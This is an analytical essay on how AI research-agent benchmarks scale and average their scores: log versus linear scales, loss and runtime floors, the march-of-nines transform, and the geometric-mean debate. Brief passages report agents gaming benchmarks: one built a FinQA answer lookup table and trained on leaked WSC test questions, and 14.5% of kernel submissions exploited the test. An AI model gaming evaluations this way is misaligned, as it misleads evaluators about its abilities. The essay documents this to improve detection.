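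METR describes the later stretch with a standard model from the economics of research, in which the effort needed for the next 1% gain is proportional to A^β, where A is the speed already reached. If β is 0, every 1% gain takes the same effort, so the log scale is exactly right. If β is positive, runtime follows a power law in total effort with exponent 1/β, so the exponent of 0.3 used earlier corresponds to a β of 3.3. Speed roughly doubled as runtime fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, with no visible rise in the effort needed for each 1% gain, which puts β near 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the bend at record 19 supports that doubt.

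Even where the log scale is straight on average, it is a bad guide to the effort behind a single result. METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records:

| Record | Reduction in time | Estimated hours | Hours per 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

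The hours per 1% differ by a factor of about 14. Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one explored for about 20 hours before finding the idea behind record 34. Across all the records, METR found essentially no correlation between the judge's effort estimates and the size of the improvement. Those estimates are not very reliable, since the judge's figure for record 46 was about 7 hours and the contributor had reported 40, but the interviews suggest the same thing.

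Log credit also doesn't track how original an idea is. Contributions that METR rates as shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21 of the total 31-fold speedup, which is 89% of the credit on a log scale. Record 12, one of the largest single improvements, came mostly from switching to a newly released library. Muon cut the training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

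### The same scale with agents' effort

On a scale where gains are linear in human effort, they may not be linear in an agent's effort. METR ran six models on the speedrun from record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. For the newer models, the speedup grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so each further gain of the same size took about twice as much money. A power law has this shape on a log scale. METR estimates that human contributors' price per 1% gain was almost constant on nearly the same stretch of the task.

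Prime Intellect's longer runs show a similar slowdown. Its agents started from 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result after one day and at the end of its run:

| Agent | Steps after 1 day | Final steps | Total days | Reduction on day 1 | Average reduction per later day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
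| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 4.0% | 0.7% |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. The first day scores 0.41 on the linear scale and 0.38 on the log scale, so the choice of scale makes little difference here, and neither score is a good measure of the agent's effort.

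Subtracting a floor before taking the logarithm would help, but not enough to make the plot straight. That would require a floor of about 2,724 steps, and the floor can't be higher than the human record of 2,600. Even with a floor of 2,600, the later period would get only 2.3 times the first day's credit, though it lasted 7.7 times as long.

The first-day figures are somewhat inflated because Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models and continued the one that looked best after 24 hours. Luck on day 1 therefore helped decide which runs appear in the table, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the sevenfold drop in Fable 5's daily progress.

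### Fraction of speedup recovered

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early records into 19 separate tasks. In each, an agent gets the training script for one record and tries to match the next, sometimes with hints about what changed. The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

FSR = (t_i − t′) / (t_i − t_(i+1))

Here t_i is the training time of the record the agent starts from, t_(i+1) is the time of the next human record, and t′ is the agent's time. The score is linear, with one record as the starting solution and the next as the reference solution. The benchmark's overall score is the average over tasks.

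Taking logarithms would make almost no difference within a task, because neighbouring records are close together. Even across the widest gap, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, the log score would never be more than about 0.05 below the linear one. Normalizing each task separately has a much larger effect, because it measures progress in equally weighted records rather than in seconds or percentages. An agent earns one point for matching record 5, which saves 7.1 minutes, and also one point for matching record 21, which saves 3.5 seconds.

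The record may be a fairly good unit of human effort. METR's totals imply about 19 hours of effort per record up to the bend and about 21 hours after it, even though the average reduction per record fell from roughly 14% to just over 1%. But these totals rest mostly on the language-model judge, which may give middling guesses for everything. Because the gaps between records vary so much, a one-second timing error changes the score by 0.28 on the last task and by about 0.001 on the first.

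Even so, records that took humans equal effort weren't equally hard for the agents. Zhao and colleagues found that models from early 2025 tended to recover less of the speedup on later records. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% on average. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 46% with every kind of hint.

Difficulty also depended on whose code the agent started from. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the speedup from record 1 to record 2. It recovered about 60% of the next speedup when it started from the human record, but only about 20% when it continued from its own version. One step later, continuing from its own code, it recovered nothing. o3-mini is now far behind the frontier, but the experiment shows that the same target can be much harder to reach from a different program, even one with a similar purpose and history.

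### Converting a score into expert hours

Some AI developers match scores to human working time. According to METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure agents' ability, the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capability report published with the model) gives the score that a human reached on each of several AI research tasks after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. An agent passes a task if it beats that score.

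One such point doesn't show whether a scale is straight between the start and that point, or beyond it, but two points on the same task would test this. Suppose an expert doubles a program's speed in 8 hours. If the log scale measured difficulty, 40 hours of work would double the speed five times, for a 32-fold speedup. If the expert reached only a 5-fold speedup after 40 hours, each hour after the eighth would have added, on average, a third as much to the log score as each of the first eight.

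With enough data points, one can draw the whole curve of human results against time and read off how long a person would need to match an agent's result. METR calls this a continuous time horizon. It uses the task's own human curve as the transform, so it passes the straight-line test for human effort by construction. The curve is hard to measure, particularly near the top, where each point takes an expert many hours.

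The speedrun shows how uncertain such conversions can be. After repeating timing runs to remove lucky results, METR credits Claude Opus 4.8 with a real improvement of about 1.5%. At 16 hours of expert work per 1%, that is worth 24 hours. METR also considered prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%, which would make the improvement worth 10 or 100 hours. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the improvement, because some of the changes were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

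RE-Bench allows a rough version of the two-point test. Its human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. At that rate they would have reached 1, the reference solutions' score, after 12.5 hours, but the reference solutions took much longer than eight hours to produce. This suggests that scores rise more slowly over time even on RE-Bench's mostly logarithmic scales, which would mean the scales still give late progress too little credit for the effort involved. The evidence is thin, since the eight-hour scores and the reference solutions may come from different people, and the average includes tasks scored without a logarithm.

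## Choosing the floor and the unit of a loss

The credit a log scale gives to late progress depends on its floor. Taking the logarithm without subtracting anything first is equivalent to setting the floor at zero.

### Why a logarithm needs a floor

A logarithm compares values by their ratio, and ratios depend on where zero is. Water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C, because 0°C is water's freezing point, not the lowest possible temperature. Similarly, a loss of 4 is twice as bad as a loss of 2 only if the lowest possible loss is 0. If no model can get below 1.5, the two losses are 2.5 and 0.5 above the minimum, so the first is five times as bad as the second.

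METR uses a floor of 1.5 for RE-Bench's Fix Embedding environment, where the loss starts at 10.5 and the reference solution reaches 2.8. The table shows how other floors would score a loss of 4.0, which is worse than the reference, and a loss of 2.6, which is better.

| Floor | Score for a loss of 4.0 | Score for a loss of 2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No logarithm (linear score) | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| −10 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
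| 0 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 (METR's choice) | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 2.7 | 0.41 | undefined |

A floor of −10 makes no sense as a loss, but it shows how the linear and log scores are related. The further the floor lies below all the results, the closer the logarithm is to a straight line between them, and the linear score is the limiting case. As the floor rises toward the reference, the last stretch takes up more and more of the scale, and the score for any result short of the reference approaches 0. Log and linear are therefore two points on a continuous range. Moving the floor from 0 to 2.5 changes the score for 4.0 by more than switching from linear to log with a floor of 0 does.

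The floor matters much less when the reference is far above it. In the restricted-architecture environment, the loss starts at 7.64 and the reference reaches 4.6. A loss halfway between the two scores 0.44 with a floor of 0, but raising the floor to 1.5 lowers the score to 0.42, and raising it to 2.5 lowers the score to 0.39.

A misplaced floor also bends a plot that should be straight. Suppose the true floor is 1.8 and each week of work halves the excess loss, so the loss falls from 3.8 to 2.8, 2.3 and 2.05. With the right floor, the logarithm of the excess loss drops by 0.69 every week. With a floor of 1.5, it drops by 0.57, 0.49 and 0.37, and the drops shrink as they do when part of a runtime is unavoidable. With a floor of 2.0, it drops by 0.81, 0.98 and 1.79, and the next halving would take the loss below the floor, where the logarithm is undefined. Setting the floor too low is safer,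 since it only understates late progress.

### How low the loss on text can go

Even a perfect predictor of text would have a loss above zero, because different words can reasonably follow the same passage. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the loss into an irreducible part and a reducible part. The irreducible part is the average entropy of the next token given the preceding text, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The reducible part is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

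Nobody can measure the irreducible part directly, since nobody has the true probabilities. Researchers instead estimate it as the constant term in a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss approaches E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies E with the entropy of natural text. But the curve levels off at E far beyond any model trained so far, so small errors in the rest of the fit can change the estimate of E.

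The original fit had such errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the reported curve didn't fit them. The optimization program had stopped too early, and the published constants had been rounded enough to bias the predictions. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The correction raised E from 1.69 to about 1.82 per token.

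E also depends on the text. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted value is 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks and stories. E depends on the tokenizer too, because each token carries more uncertainty when tokens are longer. It is also lower when the model has more context, because seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict.

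Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring loss per byte. They chose web text from August 2026 because the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. For this text they use a floor of 0.317 and consider anything from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. If a token averages 4.4 bytes, which is typical for English web text, their floor is 1.40 per token, with a plausible range of 1.14 to 1.47.

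METR's 1.5 therefore lies between these recent estimates and the older Chinchilla ones. The disagreement hardly affects scores for results that fall short of the reference. In Fix Embedding, a loss of 4.0 scores 0.69 with a floor of 1.14 and 0.63 with a floor of 1.82. Scores for very good results change more, and a loss of 2.0 would score 1.38 with the lower floor and 1.78 with the higher one.

The entropy of text may also be the wrong limit for this environment. The agent is repairing a damaged model, and it can't get the loss below its value before the damage unless it also trains the model further. If that value were 2.5, for example, a loss of 4.0 would score 0.51. A practical floor like this fits the task better than a theoretical one, but if an agent finds a way to reach or beat it, the score becomes enormous or undefined. METR's lower floor allows for losses below the original model's.

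### The hardware limit on a runtime

METR takes the logarithm of runtime without first subtracting a minimum, which assumes that the best possible runtime is zero. The real minimum is higher because a chip can perform only so many operations, and move only so many bytes to and from its memory, per second. A kernel therefore takes at least as long as the slower of its computation and its memory transfers.

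Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate this limit for 235 kernel-writing problems drawn from 124 AI models. NVIDIA, where they work, calls it the "speed of light":

T_SOL = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second)

One of their examples multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It moves 126 megabytes and does about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. The B200 chip can move 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data would take 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds.

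A benchmark could subtract this limit and take the logarithm of what remains, but the score would then go to infinity as a kernel approached the limit. Lin and colleagues use a different formula:

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the kernel's runtime and T_b is that of a baseline program. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Starting from the baseline, halving the runtime above that limit raises the score to 0.67, halving it again raises it to 0.80, and a third halving raises it to 0.89.

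This formula is closely related to a log scale. S / (1 − S) equals the baseline's excess runtime divided by the kernel's, so its logarithm is exactly a log score with the hardware limit as its floor. The formula compresses that unbounded scale into the range between 0 and 1. It behaves much like a logarithm near the baseline and flattens out near the limit. Lin and colleagues also list CUDABench, another 2026 benchmark, as scoring kernels against this kind of hardware limit.

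They argue that speedup is a poor substitute for distance to the limit. Across their workloads, the two are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.10 on logarithmic axes), and a kernel can be ten times faster than the original PyTorch program but still ten times slower than the hardware allows. But this correlation is across different problems, some of which start from much slower programs than others. On a single problem, doubling the speed always halves the ratio of runtime to the limit. The finding is a good reason not to treat equal speedups on different tasks as equally impressive, but it isn't an argument against using a log scale within one task.

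For RE-Bench's kernel, the effect of a hardware floor depends on where it lies:

| Assumed limit | Score for 2.6 ms | Score for 1.2 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (METR's choice) | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 ms | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 ms | 0.47 | 1.60 |

These limits are only illustrations, and METR's README doesn't contain enough information to calculate a real one. It gives the input as 10^11 numbers, which is probably a misprint. At one byte each, a B200 would need 12.5 milliseconds to read them, but the reference solution finishes in 1.6 milliseconds on whatever chip METR used. A floor computed from that count would be higher than the runtimes of both the reference and the starting solution.

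Computed limits can be wrong for subtler reasons. The tool that Lin and colleagues use takes into account the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it can miss shortcuts that work for repetitive data. In the other direction, overheating or a power cap can keep a chip from reaching its rated speed. A floor of zero avoids these problems, and no program can beat it, but it gives a kernel near the true limit too little credit for its last improvements.

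A computed limit is useful even if it doesn't enter the score, because a runtime below it means something is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat such a runtime as a reason to check the limit for errors and the program for cheating. They flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for exploiting the test instead of speeding up the kernel. Comparing the runtime with a limit would also catch a script that skipped the training in RE-Bench's finetuning environment.

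### The march of nines and infinite scores

For a metric such as accuracy, the best possible value seems obvious. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, use it as the floor for all 20 of their tasks, which come from published machine-learning papers. Before normalizing, they apply this transform:

φ(s) = −log10(|s − s_opt|)

Here s is the raw metric and s_opt is its best possible value, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for a forecasting error. An accuracy of 0.9 becomes 1, 0.99 becomes 2 and 0.999 becomes 3, so the result is the number of nines. The agents receive no starting solution, so a normalized score of 0 is the worst result any agent produced, and 1 is the best published result.

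Lupidi and colleagues argue that going from 0.9 to 0.99 is as significant as going from 0.99 to 0.999, because both cut the distance to the optimum tenfold. They call the transform the "march of 9s", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized for the engineering effort needed for high reliability. As a claim about effort, their argument assumes that each day of work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining error. If the error instead falls as a power law in effort with an exponent of 0.3, each additional nine multiplies the total effort by about 2,150.

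Lupidi and colleagues don't measure how much effort a nine takes on their tasks. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) don't either, though their *AI Research Preference Models* reuses the transform to "properly weight exponential progress near optimal bounds". Whether progress near the bound is exponential has to be measured, and the answer may differ between a maths test and a forecast.

For some tasks, the formal optimum is also out of reach. In one task, forecasting demand for shared rides, the best published error is 1.19. Some of that demand is surely unpredictable, so an error of 0 is as unrealistic as a runtime of 0. The transform therefore understates progress toward whatever the real limit is.

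The problem is worse where agents can reach the optimum, because a perfect result has a distance of 0 and −log10(0) is infinite. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on AIRS-Bench and had to print infinity signs in their results for two tasks: WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports.

On FinQA, the agent's four runs had an average accuracy of 0.67, well below the best published result of 0.78. But one run scored a perfect 1.0, which becomes an infinite normalized score on the log scale. This makes the agent's average normalized score infinite and ranks it above the published method, even though the other three runs must have averaged only 0.56.

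Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that infinite scores are "usually due to unfair solutions", and their audit supports this for both tasks. On FinQA, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table that matched the test questions to their answers. On WSC, it had trained on a public file that contained the benchmark's test questions.

Honest systems can get infinite scores too, especially on small tests. The published WSC accuracies are consistent with a test of 104 questions. A system that answers 99% of such questions correctly would get all 104 right about 35% of the time. The table shows what each remaining mistake is worth, assuming that the worst run got 38 questions right, which matches the normalized scores in the paper:

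| Wrong answers out of 104 | Log score |
| --- | --- |
| 4 (about the best published result) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.49 |
| 0 | infinite |

A designer could count a perfect result as half a mistake, which would give it a score of 1.73, or as a quarter of a mistake, which would give it 1.98. Either choice keeps the average finite, but the designer's constant then determines how much the last question is worth.

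For the same reason, if the floor of a log scale is the optimum, the optimum can't also be the point that scores 1. The denominator of the normalized score would be infinite, so every imperfect result would score 0, and a perfect one would be undefined (infinity divided by infinity). Lupidi and colleagues instead give a score of 1 to the best published result, which works as long as that result isn't perfect.

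The transform is also sensitive at the bottom of the scale, because errors have no upper limit. On a task that predicts the free energy of molecules, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent reduced the best published error from 7.53 to 5.55, a 26% cut, but its normalized score was only 1.011. That score implies that the worst run, which defines 0, had an error roughly a trillion times the published one. This one broken program stretched the scale so much that a real advance barely changed the score.

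### Perplexity, loss or the logarithm of loss

Loss is already a logarithm of probability, and perplexity undoes that logarithm. A designer who wants to score a language model linearly still has to decide whether to do so in perplexity or in loss, and RE-Bench adds another option by taking the logarithm of the loss. The table applies all three to Fix Embedding:

| Loss | Perplexity | Linear in perplexity | Linear in loss | Log of (loss − 1.5) |
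| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5 | 36,316 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.0 | 1,097 | 0.970 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2.8 | 16.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 12.2 | 1.0001 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

Perplexity is intuitive because a model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. It works well enough as a linear scale over a narrow range, but over a wide range it gives almost all the credit for turning a terrible model into a bad one and barely distinguishes the results people care about.

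The best argument for loss is that equal reductions mean the same thing at every level. A model's loss determines how far it can compress a text, and reducing the loss by 0.1 saves about 18 kilobytes per million tokens, whether it was 4.0 or 2.0 before. Loss also stays finite for a perfect predictor. This matters for AI4AI-Bench because Chi and colleagues assign a score of 1 to the optimum and score both perplexity and log-likelihood tasks linearly in loss. If they had taken the logarithm of the loss, as METR does, the optimum would have been infinitely far away.

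However, their optimum is a loss of exactly 0, which no model of real text can reach, and their figure of 30% for the pruning task depends on it. If the lowest possible loss is 1.5, the agent covered 48% of the distance to it, and if the lowest is 1.82, the agent covered 55%. The floor cancels out of a linear score only when both fixed points are actual results. Here the upper one is a theoretical best, so the floor affects the linear score too, and 30% is a low estimate of what the agent achieved.

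Scaling laws give a reason to take the logarithm again. In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, the excess loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents from 0.19 to 0.31 for public models. Halving the excess therefore requires a model 9 to 38 times larger, depending on the family. On this view, the value of an agent's improvement depends on how much larger a model would have to be to produce the same gain.

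If excess loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent 0.25, cutting it from 2.0 to 1.9 is equivalent to making the model 1.23 times larger, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 is equivalent to making the model 2.44 times larger. On a linear scale, these two cuts of 0.1 count equally. On a logarithmic scale of excess loss, the second counts 4.4 times as much, because each cut counts in proportion to the logarithm of the equivalent increase in size.

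This argument holds only if the floor is right, and an error in the floor matters most when the loss is close to it. The argument also fits some tasks better than others. Inventing a better way to train models is comparable to enlarging them, but in Fix Embedding the agent unscrambles a table of embeddings, and scaling laws don't describe how hard or how valuable that is. For a task like this, the case for a second logarithm is weaker than the case for plain loss, which at least has a fixed meaning in bits.

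### Accuracy and error

Error is 1 minus accuracy, so the two give identical linear scores, but their log scores can differ greatly. Going from 98% to 99% raises accuracy by about 1% but halves the error, from 2% to 1%. In natural logarithms, accuracy rises by 0.01 and error falls by 0.69.

Suppose the starting solution is 50% accurate, the reference is 99% accurate and an agent reaches 90%. The linear score is 0.82. Using the logarithm of accuracy gives 0.86, and using the logarithm of error gives 0.41. Someone who reads only that the benchmark "uses a log scale" can't tell whether the agent closed most of the gap to the reference or less than half of it.

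Percentage improvements have the same problem even without a logarithm. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) scores an agent on each of 48 tasks by its percentage improvement over a published result. One task, recognizing gestures from wireless signals, has a published accuracy of 93.94%, so even a perfect model would score 6.5%. If the benchmark measured the percentage reduction in error rate instead, a perfect model would score 100%, and halving the error would score 50% instead of 3.2%.

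Tasks that use an error metric can therefore dominate the average. GPT-5 averaged about 10% across all the tasks with the better of the two agent designs that Moukpe and colleagues tested, and a perfect result on the gesture task would have lowered that average.

AIRS-Bench avoids this inconsistency because its transform always uses the distance to the optimum, which turns every accuracy into an error rate. The same approach would allow a log scale in RE-Bench's Rust environment, even though the starting success rate is zero. The share of unsolved problems starts at 1.00 and falls to 0.87 with the reference solution. The logarithm is nearly linear over that range, so a solution halfway to the reference would score 0.48. But an agent that solved 174 of the 175 problems would score 37, compared with 7.6 on the linear scale, and an agent that solved all of them would have an infinite score.

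## Time saved, work done and proportional gain

The NanoGPT speedrun has some records that were hard to find but worth little, as well as easy ones that were worth a lot. So even a scale that measured difficulty perfectly would mislead someone who wants to know what a faster program is worth. No single scale measures value either, because value depends on what people do with the time they save.

### Three ways to value a speedup

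Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and an agent cuts this to 50 seconds and then to 25.

| Runtime | Seconds saved by this step | Runs per hour | Extra runs per hour | Speedup from this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 s | | 36 | | |
| 50 s | 50 | 72 | 36 | 2× |
| 25 s | 25 | 144 | 72 | 2× |

The second halving of runtime saves half as many seconds as the first, adds twice as many runs per hour, and gives the same proportional gain.

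The linear score is correct for a fixed workload, because the benefit of a faster program is the number of seconds it saves. If a company runs a 100-second payroll program once a night, the first halving of its runtime saves 50 seconds a night, the second saves 25, and any further speedups can save at most another 25.

Runs per hour matter when time is fixed and there is always more work to do. For example, a laboratory might rent a cluster for a week to test as many candidate molecules as possible. If each molecule is equally valuable to the laboratory, the second halving of runtime is worth twice the first. This case needs the transform f(x) = 1/x rather than a linear or log score. With 25 seconds as the reference, a runtime of 50 seconds scores 0.67 on the linear scale, 0.50 on the log scale and 0.33 on the throughput scale. In RE-Bench's kernel environment, a runtime of 2.6 milliseconds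 scores 0.68 on the linear scale and 0.55 on the log scale, and would score 0.42 on the throughput scale.

Proportional gain is a good measure for improvements that compound. If each release of a compiler makes programs 10% faster, seven releases nearly double their speed, and each release contributes the same factor regardless of order. The compiler's developers also don't know how long their users' programs run, so they can report a release's speedup as a factor but not as seconds saved.

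The logarithm can also be exactly proportional to a speedup's value in dollars. Suppose people run a program more often as it gets cheaper, so that halving the cost of a run doubles the number of runs and total spending stays at $1,000 a day. A 1% cut in the cost per run is then worth about $10 a day, whether the program takes 100 seconds or 25. Many small cuts add up to $1,000 × ln(speedup) a day, or $693 a day for every halving. Spending on the payroll program instead shrinks along with the runtime, so each further 1% cut is worth less.

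The choice between throughput and the logarithm depends on how much an extra run is worth. If the thousandth molecule is as valuable to test as the first, the laboratory should count runs. If it tests the most promising molecules first, later runs are worth less, so the value of a speedup grows more slowly than the number of runs. That growth could be logarithmic or slower still.

### The average that goes with each reading

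Benchmarks report averages over many tasks, and each way of valuing a speedup corresponds to a different kind of average. Let S₁ to Sₙ be an agent's speedups on n tasks.

The runtime savings on task i are 1 − 1/Sᵢ. Their average is 1 minus the average of the reciprocals 1/Sᵢ, and the reciprocal of that average of reciprocals is the harmonic mean H. So

mean savings = 1 − 1/H, or H = 1 / (1 − mean savings)

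Liu and colleagues point out that ranking agents by the harmonic mean gives the same order as ranking them by mean savings, if failed and slower submissions count as a speedup of 1. If every program originally took the same time, the harmonic mean is the overall speedup for someone who runs them all in sequence.

The average of the log speedups is the logarithm of the speedups' geometric mean. Their arithmetic mean measures average throughput relative to the original programs. If each program runs for an hour and its original version does one unit of work in that time, the improved versions do S₁, …, Sₙ units, respectively.

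These averages can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two programs each take 100 seconds. One agent doubles the speed of both, while another leaves the first unchanged and makes the second five times faster.

| | 2× and 2× | 1× and 5× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to run both once | 100 s | 120 s |
| Mean runtime savings | 50% | 40% |
| Harmonic mean | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Geometric mean | 2.00 | 2.24 |
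| Arithmetic mean | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Runs completed in one hour on each | 144 | 216 |

The agent with the single large success wins on the geometric and arithmetic means and loses on the harmonic mean. To win, it needs a speedup of more than 3× on that program under the arithmetic mean and more than 4× under the geometric mean. No speedup is enough under the harmonic mean, because even if the second program took no time at all, the first would still take 100 seconds. Nematallah (2026) points out in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that making one of ten equally fast programs infinitely fast raises the harmonic mean of their speeds by only 11%.

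### The dispute over the geometric mean

Computer architects have argued about these means for forty years. They compare machines by running a suite of programs on each, and they usually want to summarize the results in one number. Across more than 9,000 published results from one widely used suite, the arithmetic and harmonic means correlate strongly. But Nematallah found two servers in these results whose ranking depends on which mean is used. One has a slightly higher arithmetic mean, and the other has a harmonic mean 19% higher.

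In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that results relative to a reference machine should be averaged with the geometric mean, because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. Three imaginary computers from the best-known reply, Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), show both sides of the argument. Each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations, and speeds are in millions of operations per second.

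| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

With computer 1 as the reference, computer 2 has speedups of 0.1 and 10, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05. If computer 2 is the reference instead, computer 1 has speedups of 10 and 0.1, with the same mean, so each machine appears about five times faster than the other. The harmonic mean makes each appear about five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, and the main argument for using it is that the choice of reference machine can't affect the comparison.

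Smith accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He took the time needed to do a specified amount of computation as the ultimate measure of performance. By that measure, computer 2 is 9.1 times as fast as computer 1, because it finishes both programs in 110 seconds instead of 1,001, and the geometric mean is wrong to rate them equal. A textbook supplement, Northeastern University's *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, calculates that two such machines would tie only on a workload that ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

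The harmonic mean of the speeds avoids the error because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time. To compare with a reference machine, Smith recommends adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total. This ratio of totals is as consistent as the geometric mean, because swapping the two machines changes 9.1 to 1/9.1.

Smith also applied the geometric mean to an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, with two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X takes 20 and 40 time units on them, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric mean is 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, so Y looks faster. He notes that Fleming and Wallace had used the example to make the same point about averaging raw times. Their disagreement was therefore less about raw times than about what to do with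 times after dividing them by a reference.

Smith's argument is hard to fault if the workload is known. But a test suite is rarely anyone's workload, and how long its programs run depends on arbitrary choices by its designers. Total time gives the longest programs the most weight, which is as arbitrary as any other weighting. On one server in Nematallah's comparison, a SPEC benchmark based on the language Perl takes 503 seconds and one based on video encoding takes 113 seconds, but that doesn't make the Perl benchmark 4.5 times as important. SPEC, the industry body behind the suite, uses the geometric mean for its official scores.

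The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how much time a program takes even when that matters. Stachowiak (2009), in *Iterating SunSpider*, defended a browser benchmark that added up times. Under that benchmark, text-pattern matching became worth speeding up only once browsers had improved and it took a larger share of the total. Stachowiak objected that a geometric mean would always have made quadrupling its speed look like a good idea. If pattern matching is one of ten tests and takes 1% of the total time, quadrupling its speed saves 0.75% of the total but raises the geometric mean of the speeds by 15%.

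Another defence of the geometric mean treats a suite's programs as a sample from a larger population, a view that Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, attribute to the computer scientist John Mashey. The aim is then to estimate the speedup on a program outside the suite, and the right average depends on how speedups are distributed in the population. If the logarithms of the speedups follow a bell curve, the geometric mean is the natural estimate of a typical speedup.

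Nematallah accepts this for estimating a typical value but not for ranking systems. For ranking, he argues, the distribution is irrelevant and the designer should decide which changes count equally. If equal proportional changes should count equally, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute changes in some quantity should count equally, the arithmetic mean is right when the measurement is proportional to that quantity, and the harmonic mean is right when the measurement is inversely proportional to it.

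*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means. It allows the geometric mean only for successive accelerations of a single program, where speedups multiply. For different programs, it gives the example of a speedup of 1.05 on a program that runs for three days and a speedup of 3 on one that runs for three seconds. The first saves about 3.4 hours and the second saves two seconds, so an average of about 2 is not useful. This is a decisive objection to any unweighted mean if the two programs are someone's actual workload. Weighting the harmonic mean by the original runtimes easily fixes the problem and gives the correct overall speedup of 1.05.

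In 2024 the computer architect Lieven Eeckhout renewed the case against the geometric mean in a paper whose title begins "R.I.P. geomean speedup". He recommends a harmonic mean weighted for either equal work or equal time. Equal work means every program does the same amount of computation, as in Smith's table. Equal time means every program takes equally long on the baseline machine, which gives the plain harmonic mean of the speedups. Northeastern University's supplement also suggests equal time as a fallback when nobody can measure a real workload.

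The weighting can matter more than the choice of mean. In Smith's table, computer 3 is 25 times faster than computer 1 if the programs do equal work. If the programs take equal time on computer 1, computer 3 is ten times slower, because the first program then runs a thousand times as often and computer 3 is slow on it. Both figures are harmonic means, so anyone who reports a harmonic mean has to say what workload it assumes.

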